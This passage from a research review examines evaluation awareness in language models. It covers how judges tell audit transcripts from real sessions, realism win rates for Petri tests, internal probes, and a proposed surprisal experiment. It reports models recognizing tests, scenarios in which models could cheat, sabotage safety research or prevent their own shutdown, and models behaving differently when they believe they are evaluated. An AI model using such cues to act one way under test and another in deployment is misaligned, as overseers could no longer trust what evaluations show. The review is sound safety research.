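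If a researcher compared tests of Gemini with real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5, even a judge that could not recognize tests (*e* = 0) would score the tests 0.19 higher (0.60 − 0.41). When the same model writes both sets of transcripts, the style terms cancel, just as a preference for one display cancels in a crossed design. Li and colleagues recommend taking real transcripts from the judge's own family, since they also collect the test transcripts from the judge. If there are too few, they adjust the scores statistically, but cautiously, because the estimates for some groups are unreliable.

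The comparison with infants is imperfect because an infant's liking for movement is irrelevant to whether a hidden box exists, while a judge may have learned that a certain style is more common in tests. The judge's response to style may then be a mistaken inference about testing rather than a separate preference.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish between task-driven and environment-driven awareness of being tested. A request to make another model less inclined to protect itself may cause task-driven awareness, because it may look like a test in any setting. Awareness is environment-driven if an ordinary request to fix a bug looks like a test only because the files seem invented. Missing details such as old files and earlier messages are mostly part of the environment.

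To separate the two, the researchers at the UK AI Security Institute recorded their own use of Claude Code, a coding agent. They summarized the tasks and re-created them with a modified version of Petri, a program in which one model tests another by playing the user and making up the output of the tested model's tools. The real and re-created sessions had the same tasks but different environments. When three Claude models were shown one session of each kind and had to pick the test, the best was right 62% of the time and the others did worse than chance.

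This suggests that the judges found few gaps they could use, but writing style may have affected the result, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions and whichever model was judging wrote the re-created ones. The models still recognized scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often citing the high stakes. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because people may not yet use models for such tasks.

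Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code to work from. They showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one real, and measured how often the judge picked the test as more realistic. This "realism win rate" would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Across five scenarios in which a coding agent could cheat, the real material raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

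In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit. More realistic user messages made the simulated users more believable, but the judge could still recognize the tests by how the story unfolded and by its harmful content. In these cases, the content of the test seems to matter more than missing details.

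Kissane and colleagues also compared tests of Sonnet 4.5 with tests of a DeepSeek model and found that which model wrote the transcript had no notable effect on the win rate. This seems to conflict with *EvalDetectBench*, but their comparison used only one scenario and 10 tests of each model, and they varied the test transcripts, not those of real sessions.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two further improvements in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In one, Petri drafts four versions of each message, revises them with feedback from a copy of the tested model, and uses the version the copy picks as the most realistic. In the other, the tested model runs inside the software that real users have, such as Claude Code. The tested model also served as the judge.

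| Realism win rate | All scenarios, before | With revised messages | Coding scenarios, before | With real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

They then re-created 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message and paired each with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither improvement by itself raised the win rate to 20%. The task was the same in both transcripts, so these judges must have used something in the environment. It may equally have been a missing detail or inconsistent tool output.

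### Results on absent cues

Most of the direct evidence concerns cues that are present in the text. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added a short note to otherwise identical prompts. When the note stated that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation, four models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often than without a note. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for suspecting a test, which include rigid formatting and questions they remember from known benchmarks.

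Two studies varied which details were missing. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with one that described real deployment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces and varied 12 features independently, including the amount of content irrelevant to the main event (for example, 8 or 16 emails to sort) and whether the model's action would have its intended effect. They then counted how often three Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested.

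Together with results from the studies of realism, these are the findings that bear on missing details:

| What was missing | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Untidiness | With real files and tools, a judge that spotted the test was much less likely to call it "too clean" (Kissane and colleagues) | The judge knew that one transcript was a test, and the analysis covered one scenario |
| Spontaneity | A question about spontaneous phrasing and follow-ups was among the most useful for four of six judges (Li and colleagues) | Formal wording is also a cue that is present |
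| A system prompt | Models said they were in a test at least about as often as with the deployment prompt, which gave 15% to 55% (*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*) | The models had to say which condition they were in |
| Irrelevant content | A modest effect on mentions of testing in two of three models (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Having fewer emails need not violate an expectation |
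| Consequences | An effect about as large as that of a threat to the model or a conflict over goals (Järviniemi and colleagues) | The text itself often revealed that the action would fail |

The effects in the last row at most roughly doubled the odds that a model mentioned testing. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise the rate from 20% to 33%.

The "too clean" result comes closest to the argument because it concerns the absence of the mess found in real projects. But supplying real code both fills gaps and replaces invented code, so the judge may have been reacting to either change. A model's written reasons may also be rationalizations, as Katz warned. Järviniemi and colleagues have the stronger design. They varied each feature independently, so they could estimate its separate effect, and they did not ask the models about testing. However, they could count only what the models said.

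The empty system prompt resembles a neutral history, because it gives the model no information about its setting. Models did not assume by default that they were in real use. This is a problem for the argument, because a model has to expect real use, or at least know what it normally looks like, before it can treat a missing detail as evidence against real use. Kissane and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests, so its idea of real use was partly inaccurate.

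### What a model represents and what it says

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined whether the activations of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, differ between tests and real use. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

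The models rarely mentioned this difference. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to the benchmark from each model, and at least 93.9% of them showed no sign of awareness of being tested when another model checked them. The correlation between the probe's reading and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. Yet pushing the activations toward the "evaluator" side made the models mention testing more, so the internal difference can affect what they write.

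The low correlation is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems. All the prompts in that comparison came from tests, so a perfect probe would have classified them all alike, leaving little variation to correlate. Hardly any of the responses mentioned testing, which limited the variation further. A safer conclusion is that a model's not mentioning testing is poor evidence that it has not distinguished a test from real use.

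The probe may also be responding to the prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a set of 5,733 prompts that pairs each format (benchmark or casual) with each context (test or real use). The best open model's AUROC on this set was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, near chance, because it treated prompts in benchmark format as tests whatever their context.

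Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across as many as 37 open models, including the ability to classify transcripts, the accuracy of internal probes and sensitivity to how a request is framed. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant. In that pair, models that were better at recognizing tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79). Noise could explain some of the disagreement, since many models classified transcripts only slightly better than chance. Even so, researchers cannot substitute one of these measures for another.

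It is also uncertain how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic.

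### Measuring surprise at one missing detail

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spontaneous mentions of testing as a lower limit on evaluation awareness, and the ability to pick out tests when asked as something closer to an upper limit. They also note that nobody can yet measure unspoken awareness directly. A violation-of-expectation measure, which none of these studies has used, could help fill this gap because it would not require asking the model about testing or relying on what it says.

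Such a measure would need transcripts that match except in one expected detail. Suppose a user tells a coding agent either that five people have worked on a project for two years or that she started it alone that morning. She later asks the agent to look at the project's record of changes, which shows either many entries by several people or a single entry from that day. These four versions form the same crossed design as the stories about the key. The researcher measures the surprisal of each record after each history, so neither the style of the transcript nor the length of the record can produce the difference of differences.

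A third history, in which the user does not mention the project's age, matters most for the argument about testing. In a real test, the model usually isn't told that a detail ought to be there, so it has to form that expectation on its own. If it does, a single entry should be more surprising when the user hasn't mentioned the project's age than when she has said that the project is new. Researchers could start with real sessions to keep everything else realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions for a different purpose and checks whether each continuation is less realistic than its source.

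A model could be surprised by a missing detail without believing that it is being tested. Suppose that 5% of a model's sessions are tests, and that the record has only one entry in 60% of tests and 20% of real sessions. A single entry has a surprisal of about 2.2 bits and raises the probability of a test from 5% to 14% by Bayes' rule. Suppose also that the project's license file is missing in 2% of both test and real sessions. Its absence has a much higher surprisal of 5.6 bits, but the probability of a test stays at 5%. The model might reasonably conclude that somebody forgot the file.

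The researcher therefore needs a second measurement, such as a probe for "test" read before and after the record appears. Without it, the experiment would show only that the model has learned what projects usually contain. The reading should move toward "test" when the detail is more often missing in tests, but not when an equally surprising absence is unrelated to testing. Because the versions have the same format, the probe could not succeed by detecting a benchmark's layout. If erasing the internal signal for the missing entries also reversed this shift, that would be good evidence that the model had used the absence to recognize the test.

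Surprisal may also be a poor measure in deployed chat models. Developers usually train a chat model to produce responses, not to predict user messages or tool output. The probabilities it assigns to a record of changes may therefore reflect its earlier training on public text more than any expectation about its own sessions. A positive control, such as a tool result that contradicts the user's previous message, would show whether surprisal works in this setting.

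Limited access is another obstacle. The experiment requires the probability a model assigns to text it reads, but providers that release probabilities have often limited them to a few candidates for the next word the model writes. Li and colleagues note that outside researchers also cannot examine the activations of closed models. Developers could run the full experiment on their own models, but outside testers would need the developer's cooperation or a model with downloadable weights.
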